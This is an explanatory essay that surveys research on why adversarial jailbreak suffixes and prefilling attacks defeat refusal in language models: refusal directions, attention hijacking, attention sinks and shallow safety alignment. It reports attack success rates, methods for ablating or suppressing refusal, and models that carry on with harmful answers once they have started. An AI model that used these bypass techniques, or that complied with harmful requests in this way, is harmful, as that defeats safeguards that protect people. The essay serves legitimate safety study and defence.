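| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

Transfer was substantial within the Qwen family, even to a model nearly 60 times larger, and mostly disappeared outside it. This doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because models in one family tend to share their architecture, vocabulary, pretraining and later training. The task also differs from refusing harmful requests, because sending an ordinary email is harmless in itself and the agent's mistake is to take orders from the wrong person.

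Hofer and colleagues also tried readable attacks written by another language model. These attacks succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, roughly twice GCG's rate, and about 5% of the time on GPT-5. Over repeated attempts, though, the more general version succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks. The comparison with GCG favours the readable attacks because they were optimised with access to GPT-5's replies, whereas the GCG strings had to transfer from a small open model.

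### What tests on closed systems cannot show

A commercial chatbot is a model inside a larger system, and outsiders usually cannot tell which part of the system stopped an attack. Zou and colleagues suspected that Claude's chat interface in 2023 screened messages with a content filter before they reached the model, and that the API did not. If a filter blocks the suffix, the result does not show whether the model itself would have refused.

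Developers can also change a system after an attack becomes public. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their strings before publishing, and expected the published examples to stop working. If the same strings later fail, the cause might be better safety training or only a patch against those strings. Meade and colleagues largely left closed models out of their analysis for these reasons.

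Luo and Han had the same problem with the most advanced closed models. Their attacks almost never succeeded in pilot runs, which they attribute to extensive internal safety mechanisms, and they chose older or smaller models for the main study. They add that a provider may apply stricter filters to an account after repeated violations. Testing would then change the system, and two researchers who send identical prompts might get different results.

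A failed attack on a closed system is therefore harder to interpret than a successful one. A success shows that the suffix got past the filters and the model complied, while a failure could be due to the model, a filter, a patch or the account. The low success rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are encouraging for the security of those products, but they are weak evidence that refusal in the underlying models has become any deeper. Luo and Han suggest that researchers could work through developers' testing programmes, where they might be able to control the safety settings.

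## What a suffix changes inside the model

Researchers who have a model's parameters can record its activations and attention as it processes a request. They can then compare a run that ends in refusal with one in which a suffix has led the model to answer.

An activation is a long list of numbers that represents what the model has computed so far about one token. The model updates these lists in a series of steps called layers, and most chat models have a few dozen layers. Attention is the part of a layer that brings information from other tokens into a token's activation. In these models, that information can come only from earlier tokens.

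A suffix can't change how the model processes the words of the request, because the request comes first and its tokens have the same activations whether or not a suffix follows. A suffix can only affect later positions, which are mainly the answer and the chat-template tokens that close the user's message.

### The refusal direction

Much of what researchers know about refusal inside a model goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations on the chat-template tokens after each instruction. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not written anything. The refusal direction *v* is the difference between the two averages:

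v = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ(harmful) − (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ(harmless)

Here *a* is the activation for one instruction, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of harmful and harmless instructions. The result is a vector pointing from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Each layer and each template token gives a slightly different vector, so the researchers tested them on further instructions and kept the one that gave the most control over refusal.

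They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction, by setting that component of every activation to zero, made the models answer harmful requests they had refused before.

The removal did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse.

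Refusal in these models therefore depends on a component that someone can switch off almost in isolation, as one would expect on the surface-mapping reading. However, a single direction did not account for all of Llama-2 7B's safe behaviour. With the direction removed, the model gave harmful answers to 80% of requests when it had no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), but only 23% with its default one. It is also unclear what the direction represents. The researchers chose it for its effect on refusal, and they say it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". If it does, removing it would be closer to stopping the model from recognising danger than to disabling an automatic response.

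The same paper includes a preliminary look at adversarial suffixes. The researchers took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and ran the model on 128 harmful instructions, each presented alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The last token's activation aligned strongly with the refusal direction when the instruction was alone or followed by a random string. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The random-string control shows that adding arbitrary gibberish is not enough to suppress refusal. But the experiment tested only one suffix on one very small model, and Arditi and colleagues do not present it as a full explanation.

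### How far a suffix pushes

Ball and colleagues repeated the measurement on a much larger scale. They used Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. For each model, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, with a different random start each time, which produced 10,000 suffixes. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model. Another language model judged the answers, and in a check it agreed with human judges 98.65% of the time.

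Their main quantity is the suffix push, which measures how far a suffix moves the activation away from refusal. If *a* is the activation for the request alone and *a′* the activation with the suffix attached, then

push = a · v − a′ · v

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, which gives the activation's alignment with the refusal direction. Ball and colleagues also measured the orthogonal shift, which is how far the suffix moves the activation perpendicular to the refusal direction.

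Take the kitchen assistant that has learned not to suggest desserts, and suppose that its activations had only two numbers. The average activation is (4, 3) for requests it refuses and (1, −1) for ordinary ones, so the refusal direction is (3, 4). "Suggest a dessert" on its own gives (4, 2), and its alignment is 4 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 20. Two invented suffixes change this as follows:

| Input | Activation | Alignment with refusal | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
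|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (4, 2) | 20 | | |
| Request with suffix A | (1, 0) | 3 | 17 | 1.2 |
| Request with suffix B | (8, −1) | 20 | 0 | 5.0 |

Suffix B moves the activation further but doesn't change its alignment, so the assistant should still refuse. Suffix A lowers the alignment to 3, close to the average of −1 for ordinary requests, so it is much more likely to work.

The researchers then used logistic regression to predict which pairs would succeed. The coefficients below show how the odds of success change when a feature rises by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a coefficient of 3 by about 20.

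| Feature | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of the request alone | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push is the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own alignment matters more. The signs in the first two rows make sense if success depends on the refusal signal that remains, which is the starting alignment minus the push (20 − 17 = 3 for suffix A). A high starting alignment should then hinder an attack, and a large push should help it. This may also explain the exception, because starting alignment varied most across requests on Vicuna, and a feature that varies more gets a larger coefficient when researchers scale features by their spread.

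The orthogonal shift looked more important when the researchers tested it alone, and its coefficient was positive on all four models. The coefficient became negative on Vicuna and Llama 2 when they added push to the regression. This is probably because a suffix that disturbs the activations a lot tends to do so in every direction, but the movement away from refusal is what matters.

Suffixes made for one request worked slightly better on requests with similar meanings, but similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any model. The effect should be stronger if suffixes worked by engaging with the topic, because a suffix made for one request about fraud would then do well on other requests about fraud. The three features in the table, together with their interactions, explained between 50% and 69% of the variation on three of the models and 19% on Llama 3.2.

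These results are partly expected, because the refusal direction is chosen for its control over refusal, and most methods that stop a model refusing should therefore reduce its activations' alignment with that direction. The results also make it unlikely that suffixes usually work by leaving the refusal signal intact and interfering with whatever turns it into a refusal. They don't explain how a nonsensical string changes the signal.

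The evidence is also mostly correlational. Ball and colleagues tried two interventions, which both had small effects. Rewording requests to align more with refusal made them harder to attack, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Changing the GCG objective to reward push raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, and rewarding push too heavily lowered it. If push alone explained why suffixes work, optimising for it should have helped more, although this is hard to test on such a resistant model.

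The regression showed much the same pattern for suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen as it had within Qwen. So few attacks succeeded from Qwen to Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, that no feature was a significant predictor. These results therefore help explain why transfer happens when it does, but provide very little evidence about why it fails.

### How a suffix captures attention

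Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and collect different kinds of information. For the token at position *i*, one head's output is a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it:

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W aⱼ, where Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = 1

Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, and W is a fixed transformation that determines what the head passes on. Because the weights add up to 1, any weight that goes to the suffix is taken from the other tokens.

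Suppose an attention head at the last template token gives 80% of its weight to a harmful request and 20% to other tokens. At full weight, the request would contribute 10 units along the refusal direction and the other tokens would contribute nothing, so the head adds 8 units of refusal signal. Now someone appends a suffix that takes 70% of the weight and leaves the request with 20%. If the suffix tokens contribute nothing, the signal falls to 2. If they would contribute −3 at full weight, the signal falls to 0.2 × 10 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.1. A suffix can therefore dilute the refusal signal or counteract it, and one string may do both.

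Arditi and colleagues found signs that an adversarial suffix dilutes attention to the harmful instruction. They examined the eight attention heads in Qwen 1.8B that normally contributed most to the refusal direction. Without a suffix, these heads attended mainly to the instruction. Adding the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to the suffix and sharply reduced their contribution to the refusal direction. Random strings had much less effect.

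Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested the causal role of attention in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, using the set of about 1,200 suffixes described earlier. A suffix could influence the answer directly, if the answer's tokens attend to it, or indirectly, if the chat-template tokens attend to it first and carry its influence forward. When the researchers stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly all of the attacks failed. They also copied the template tokens' activations from successful attacks into failed ones, which made most of the failed attacks succeed.

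The first experiment shows that the attack depends on the route through the template tokens, and the second shows that what happens on those few tokens is usually enough. Together, they locate the effect much more precisely than a correlation could.

The template tokens also help explain universality. They are the same for every request, so a suffix that controls them does not need to relate to the request's topic. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how strongly each suffix dominated the information flowing into the template tokens, and found that more dominant suffixes worked on more requests.

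Different model families use different template tokens, so shared tokens can't explain why suffixes transfer between families. If the same mechanism is responsible in each family, the models share a tendency to determine refusal at the position of those tokens.

The researchers used their findings to build a defence that weakens the suffix's influence on the model's attention. It at least halved the attack success rate and barely reduced the model's general usefulness.

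The defence's small effect on normal performance suggests that ordinary text seldom depends on this kind of attention. That favours the input-quirk reading, because it means the suffix puts the model into a state that normal use rarely produces. But a defence that halves the success rate still lets many attacks through, and attackers who can run a new search against the defended model might find strings that influence the template tokens in ways the defence does not catch.

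An attack can also work without capturing most of the attention. In *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026), nonsense placed in front of the request worked even though attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request. This may be because tokens attend to earlier tokens. Text in front of a request can therefore change the activations on the request's own tokens, so it may not have to compete with them for attention later.

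### Attention sinks

Attention sinks may partly explain why a handful of nonsense tokens can attract so much attention. They are a feature of language models that has no particular connection with safety. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* explains that attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that has nothing useful to collect still has to put its weight somewhere. Models learn to put it on certain tokens, usually the first few in the text, and these tokens are the sinks. Gu, Pang and colleagues found them across language models, including small ones, and across many kinds of input.

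*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. When the researchers amplified the influence of these sinks, attack success rose by up to 276%, and when they weakened it, attack success fell by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so a 276% rise would take a success rate of 20% to about 75%, and an 84% fall would take a rate of 50% to 8%.

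The success rate rose when the researchers increased the influence of the sinks and fell when they reduced it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The paper describes the changes caused by sink tokens as "aligned with the refusal direction", which sounds as if they should increase refusal, but it also states that these changes add up across layers to suppress the model's alignment with refusal. Both statements can be true if the changes lie along the same line as the refusal direction but point the opposite way. They would then be small steps that add up to a large suffix push.

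Attention sinks can cause failures that don't involve refusal. Language models asked to repeat one word many times sometimes drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* traces this to long repetitions that disrupt the circuit responsible for attention sinks, and identifies non-repeating strings that disrupt it in a similar way. Strange strings can therefore exploit a general weakness, as the input-quirk reading holds.

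However, a model that fails while repeating a word stops doing the task, whereas a model given an adversarial suffix does the task it had refused, often competently. The sink mechanism helps explain how nonsense text can influence the model, but not why the model answers the request instead of producing incoherent text.

### Which parts of the refusal signal fall

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found that jailbreaks affect attention heads selectively. They tested several kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Among more than 400 heads examined in each model, they found about 20 that responded to harmful requests but were much less active than usual during successful attacks. Most of these were in the first few layers. Slightly fewer heads, mainly in the middle layers, became more active under attack. If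 a suffix simply overwhelmed the model, one would expect a more uniform effect across refusal-related heads.

To test whether the suppressed heads mattered, Yin and colleagues pushed the heads' outputs away from refusal without putting any attack in the prompt. Doing this to only eight heads made Llama-3 answer 95% of the requests it had refused, and Llama-2 82%. With about 20 randomly chosen heads, the rates were 4% and 10%. The answers stayed coherent and on topic. The researchers caution that suppressing these heads is sufficient to stop a refusal, but that real attacks may also use other mechanisms.

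They also split each head's activity into the parts that came from the harmful request and from the attack text. The request contributed about equally to both groups of heads. The attack text pushed the first group's activity far below the level typical of harmless text and the second group's far above it. In terms of the earlier example, the attack text counteracted the refusal signal in the first group as well as diluting it. It is less clear what the second group responds to, since much of its extra activity came from the attack text and not from the harmful words.

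Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass the model's safety signals without erasing them. At first sight this conflicts with the finding on Qwen 1.8B, where the refusal signal fell to the level of harmless requests. The two studies measured different things. The earlier one looked at the total alignment of the last token's activation, whereas this one averaged the strength of activity over many heads and ignored its sign, so a head working strongly against refusal counts as active. Even on that measure, activity under attack was only 56% of its usual level for harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. A good deal of activity can therefore persist in separate heads while the total no longer favours refusal. (What such activity implies about the model's recognition of harm is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

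The samples are also small and unusual. Of roughly 10,000 attempted attacks, only 378 on Llama-2 and 176 on Llama-3 turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and the analysis uses only those. These attacks come from a mixture of methods, many of which use readable text, so the figures may not describe GCG suffixes.

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* offers further evidence that refusal is spread across the model. The paper introduces a suffix search that targets the refusal direction. The search worked better when it tried to suppress the direction at all layers and positions than at just one layer and one position. One direction may be enough to describe the signal, but the signal appears in many places, and a successful suffix has to reduce it in enough of them.

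### A failure of reading or a failure of refusal

On this evidence, a suffix obscures the request at the point where the model settles whether to refuse. The template tokens normally collect the information that the request is dangerous, but with a suffix in place they collect mostly other information. This looks a lot like a failure of reading. A person who agreed to what a letter asked after missing its crucial sentence would not have shown bad values by doing so.

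Something similar happens with rules unrelated to safety. *Logicbreaks* (2024) describes a small test in which the prompt included a rule for answering questions about sweet potatoes. Adding an instruction to disregard the preceding text reduced the model's attention to the rule in several layers. That instruction was in plain English, so it is only partly comparable to an adversarial suffix, but the result suggests that the loss of attention can affect any content in the prompt, not just content related to harm.

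The comparison with a missed sentence fails once the model begins to write. The answer is about the request, often in detail, so the model must have had access to it. The suffix doesn't change the activations on the request's tokens, and every new token of the answer can draw on them. The model therefore uses the request to generate its answer, even though it failed to use it when determining whether to refuse.

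This favours the surface-mapping reading on one point. If refusal depended on the same processing as understanding the request, a suffix could hardly remove refusal and leave understanding intact. In these models the two separate easily, at a few formatting tokens.

But the separation looks this clean partly because of the search method. GCG's target opening repeats the request, so the search discards strings that would make the model lose the topic. Such strings do exist. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that very long suffixes often led a model to answer an unrelated request. The surviving suffixes therefore show that a suffix can disturb refusal selectively, but not that strange input generally disturbs refusal before anything else.

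A narrow mechanism also doesn't show that no value lies behind it. Any value has to affect behaviour through some connection, and cutting that connection locates it without showing what it was connected to. The better argument for the surface-mapping reading is that the model keeps writing. If it held a value against causing harm, it would have many chances to stop, since the harmful request is still available to it at every token. A brief lapse in attention before the first word does not explain why it continues.

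All of these measurements come from fairly small open models. The suffix studies with the most data used models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues consider their results on a 70-billion-parameter model preliminary because so few attacks on it succeeded. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, larger models resisted the attacks, but the researchers had limited computing power, so a longer search might have succeeded. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on closed commercial models because they have no access to the activations. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are a further open question, because whether they refuse might be determined somewhere in the long stretch of text between the template tokens and the answer.

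## How far into an answer safety training reaches

A harmful answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and the model could stop and refuse at any of them, but it usually carries on. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that this is because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so once an answer begins without the usual refusal, the model behaves much as it would have without the training.

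### Measuring output depth

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they came from. They gave both models the same harmful request and the first part of the same harmful answer, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ:

KL(t) = Σᵥ P(v) · ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

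Here *t* is the position in the answer and *v* runs over the vocabulary. P(v) is the chat model's probability for token *v*, given the request and the first t − 1 tokens of the answer, and Q(v) is the base model's. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when both models give every token the same probability.

Suppose that only two things can happen at the first token: the model starts to refuse or it starts to help. The chat model gives refusal a probability of 0.96 and the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is then

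0.96 · ln(0.96 / 0.10) + 0.04 · ln(0.04 / 0.90) ≈ 2.17 − 0.12 = 2.05 nats

Some way into a harmful answer, suppose the chat model gives a particular word a probability of 0.30 and the base model gives it 0.25. Treating all other words as a single alternative, the divergence is

0.30 · ln(0.30 / 0.25) + 0.70 · ln(0.70 / 0.75) ≈ 0.055 − 0.048, or about 0.006 nats

At the first token, training has almost reversed what the model would do. At the later one, it has changed very little.

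To measure the divergence, the researchers used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 to generate harmful answers to 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. In both the Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

KL divergence measures any difference between two models, including tone and layout, so it can't show by itself that the early changes make a model safe. Qi and colleagues tested this more directly. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin with similar phrases, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal.

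Safety training could therefore make a model score well on safety tests just by teaching it a stock opening. The divergence measurements suggest, but don't prove, that much of the training's effect comes from this shortcut.

### What happens after a harmful opening

The researchers also tested the idea by prefilling, which meant fixing the first tokens of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer to match a harmful one and letting the model continue. With no fixed tokens, the model almost never gave a harmful answer. It did so 42% of the time with five fixed tokens and more than 50% of the time with ten.

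A GCG suffix succeeded on 36.5% of the same requests, so five tokens of fluent English did at least as well as an optimised string of gibberish. This favours the surface-mapping reading, because the failure does not depend on strange input. A suffix can get the model past the opening of its answer, and Qi and colleagues point out that sampling many answers with more randomness sometimes does too.

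Prefilling is also unnatural, as an advocate of the input-quirk reading could point out. A safety-trained model hardly ever encounters a harmful opening in its own answer unless someone has put it there. But the opening is readable and plainly harmful, so if anything it gives the model more evidence than the request alone that the answer is going wrong.

Safety training still had some effect beyond the opening, but not enough to rely on. The rate levels off at 57% with 40 fixed tokens, counting only answers that the judge gave its highest score for harmfulness. Otherwise, the model refused, drifted or produced something milder.

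Newer models show the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that prefilling an answer with 25 harmful tokens reduced refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. The researchers looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a model that steered towards harmless content without announcing a refusal would count as failing. Some frontier models can also detect that the start of their answer was prefilled, and sometimes disavow it, so prefilling tests on these models partly measure that ability.

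### Why training stops at the opening

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

If the first token of an answer has a probability of 0.001 and the rest has a probability of 0.9 given that token, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. Training can make this probability arbitrarily small by lowering only the first token's probability. An attacker who supplies the first token still gets the rest nine times out of ten.

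Qi and colleagues explain why the usual training methods don't change the second factor. People who write example answers for a model have no reason to write one that starts explaining a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model generates itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, training rarely penalises what would follow a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that even examples of refusals mostly teach the model the opening. During training, the adjustment at each token depends on how badly the model predicted it. A base model gives "I cannot" a low probability after a harmful request, so the adjustment there is large. Given that opening, it already predicts most of the remaining refusal fairly well, so the later adjustments are smaller. Lyu and colleagues prove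 that if the base model becomes almost certain of each next token after some point, fine-tuning in small steps barely changes its predictions after that point. The proof covers both training on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The theorem describes an idealised version of the effect, because its assumption is stronger than what was observed. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but stayed well short of certainty, at roughly 0.5. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so more of the training signal corrects the parameters that control them.

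GCG's suffix search is well suited to exploiting this weakness because its loss covers only the agreeing opening, the part of the answer that safety training has changed most. The harmful content is already likely once that opening is in place, so the search only has to produce the opening. The attention-blocking experiments described in the previous section also place the suffix's decisive effect at the boundary between the request and the answer.

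Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six training steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions for the first few tokens changed most. They then repeated the training with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, set much higher for the first five tokens than for the rest. The final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is better evidence than the divergence curves, because the researchers intervened on the opening tokens and most of the safe behaviour survived.

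### Teaching a model to recover

If the problem is that models are never trained to stop partway through a harmful answer, one remedy is to train them to do so. Qi and colleagues built training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. These examples read oddly because a person would not write that way. The researchers used 256 harmful requests, pairing them half of the time with an ordinary refusal and half of the time with a refusal that followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also included harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers.

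The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this recovery training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The model lost little of its general usefulness. In a standard comparison against an older OpenAI model, judges preferred its answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

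Recovery training nearly eliminated the success of prefilling, but suffixes kept about half of their success on the HEx-PHI requests and 29% of it on AdvBench. If a suffix only produced an agreeing opening, both attacks should have weakened by similar amounts. One likely reason they didn't is that a suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes, so it can keep weakening refusal after the opening. Output depth therefore explains much of why suffixes work, but not all of it. Qi and colleagues also warn that attacks designed against the new training might still succeed.

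Zhang and colleagues later tested how far the recovery extends. They took a version of Gemma-2-9B with this kind of training and started its response with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, five times the longest start in the original recipe. It refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. They describe this as merely moving the point of failure deeper. That is fair as a security assessment, but the model did learn to recover from starts much longer than those in the recipe.

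Lyu and colleagues studied the position of harmful text instead of its length. They tested what a model does when the text appears partway through its refusal. The table shows the percentage of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers that were harmful after each of three kinds of further training. Each test used 25 tokens of harmful text.

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through a refusal |
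|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8 | 18.4 |
| Recovery from harmful text at any point | 6.5 | 2.7 |

Practice with harmful openings also helped with harmful text elsewhere in the answer, but less. Practice throughout the answer closed most of the gap and reduced the success of GCG suffixes from 34.5% on the original chat model to 2.5%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is that a language model tends to continue whatever text it has most recently been producing, wherever in the answer that text begins, and that depth is therefore not quite the right concept.

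Recovery examples are not the only way to extend the effect of training. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used ordinary pairs of safe and unsafe answers but presented them in three stages, from easy to hard. A pair counted as easy if the untrained model's own response already resembled the safe answer. They started from three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safety training had been stripped out, so that any safe behaviour had to come from the new training. For each token *y* at position *t* of an unsafe answer, they measured

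suppression(t) = ln p_before(yₜ) − ln p_after(yₜ)

The average suppression at tokens 20 to 100 was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training. A value of 3.3 means that training made the token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 means about 8,000 times less likely.

Averaged over the three models, staged training also reduced the success rate of prefilling from 45% to 23%, and that of GCG suffixes transferred from another model from 24% to 9%. These attack results are better evidence of improvement than the suppression figures. Ordinary training had already made each of these later tokens 27 times less likely, yet prefilling still worked nearly half the time. A model can avoid one wording of a harmful answer and give the same information in other words. The unsafe answers used to measure suppression also came from the same collection as the training data, and DPO directly lowers the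 probability of such answers.

### Whether an early decision can express a value

Evidence that safety training reaches only "a few tokens deep" does not by itself show that a model holds no values. People with firm values often decide quickly. A doctor asked to sign a false death certificate may refuse before hearing the whole request, and nobody would think the refusal less principled for that. A value may also have no further effect once a refusal has begun, since a model without safety training would continue the refusal anyway.

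*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to assess a conversation, commit to a decision and only then reply, so the decision is early but considered. The difference between the trained and untrained models spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Overwriting the decision made the replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. A plot of KL divergence for this model would also show most of the change in one small region, even though that region contains an assessment of the request. The shape of the curve therefore can't show whether a model assessed a request or responded by reflex.

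The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the localised refusal components researchers have found in particular models suggest that refusal is partly modular, but do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

The stronger evidence against the view that refusals reflect a value is that most of the chat models in these experiments continued a harmful answer once it had been started. A model that held such a value should have stopped, since both the request and the harmful text were in its context. Lyu and colleagues' test is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that a model commits to a decision early in its answer. The answer already contained part of a refusal, and if that refusal had expressed a settled decision, a short piece of harmful text should not have overturned it in three cases out of four.

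A prefilled answer misleads the model about what it has already chosen to do, because the model has no memory of its decision apart from the text. Few people have had to resist continuing an answer that someone else wrote for them. This makes the failure more understandable, but it also implies that the model's disposition against harm is weaker than its tendency to stay consistent with the preceding text, and so offers little protection when the two conflict.

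When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker tokens that normally open the model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, many models stopped and refused, which showed that the disposition to refuse had not disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The inserted tokens add no information about the request and only recreate the position at which the model learned to refuse. Refusal therefore looks like a response to a particular place in the format, which is consistent with the surface-mapping reading.

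Recovery training complicates this conclusion. A few hundred examples were enough to make one model break off harmful answers it had never seen. So little training seems unlikely to have given it a new understanding of harm. It probably already had most of the understanding it needed but lacked practice in acting on it midway through an answer. The original models may have had a narrow disposition to avoid harm that a developer could widen with little training, which is less pessimistic than concluding that they had learned only a pattern of words.

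### Models that reason before answering

Most of this evidence comes from models that start their answer immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens and gives them many opportunities to reconsider. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no special training against the attacks, and found that more reasoning generally made the attacks less successful. In many cases the success rate fell towards zero, with some important exceptions.

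Researchers disagree about how much deliberation that reasoning involves. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated several chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests and several answers from each chain. In all four models they studied, answers from the same chain agreed with one another more than answers to the same request from different chains. The reasoning therefore affects whether the model refuses.

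The next tests used requests for which the outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought. In a version of Llama that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model complied. It complied nearly every time after one opening sentence but refused every time after another with almost the same meaning. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies, the decision formed more gradually. Removing a refusal direction worked less reliably on the four reasoning models than on ordinary chat models, and it did more damage to their other abilities.

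Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, which tested GPT-OSS-20B and three other models. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would refuse or answer, using its activation at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the classifier correctly identified which was which between 84% and 95% of the time. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. The text sometimes switched between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply, but between 71% and 92% of those switches had no detectable effect on the answer.

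The two studies can be reconciled because they looked at different sets of requests. Ri and colleagues averaged over all kinds of requests, many of which are clear enough to settle at once, and they note that an early decision is not in itself a failure. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the requests on which reasoning made the most difference. Current models seem to deliberate about refusal, but only in a minority of cases, and the kind of safety training also seems to matter.

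The start of the reasoning can be as fragile as the start of an ordinary answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the refusal signal in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 dropped sharply at the first token of the reasoning, where these models tend to write "Okay" or "Alright". Replacing that token with a single safety-related word cut the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5%. They also trained a special token for the same position, which reduced harmful answers to plain requests from 37.3% to 2.2%, but GCG suffixes still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 62.0%. They suggest that jailbreak prompts act earlier, on the model's assessment of the request, which is consistent with recovery training only partly protecting against suffixes.

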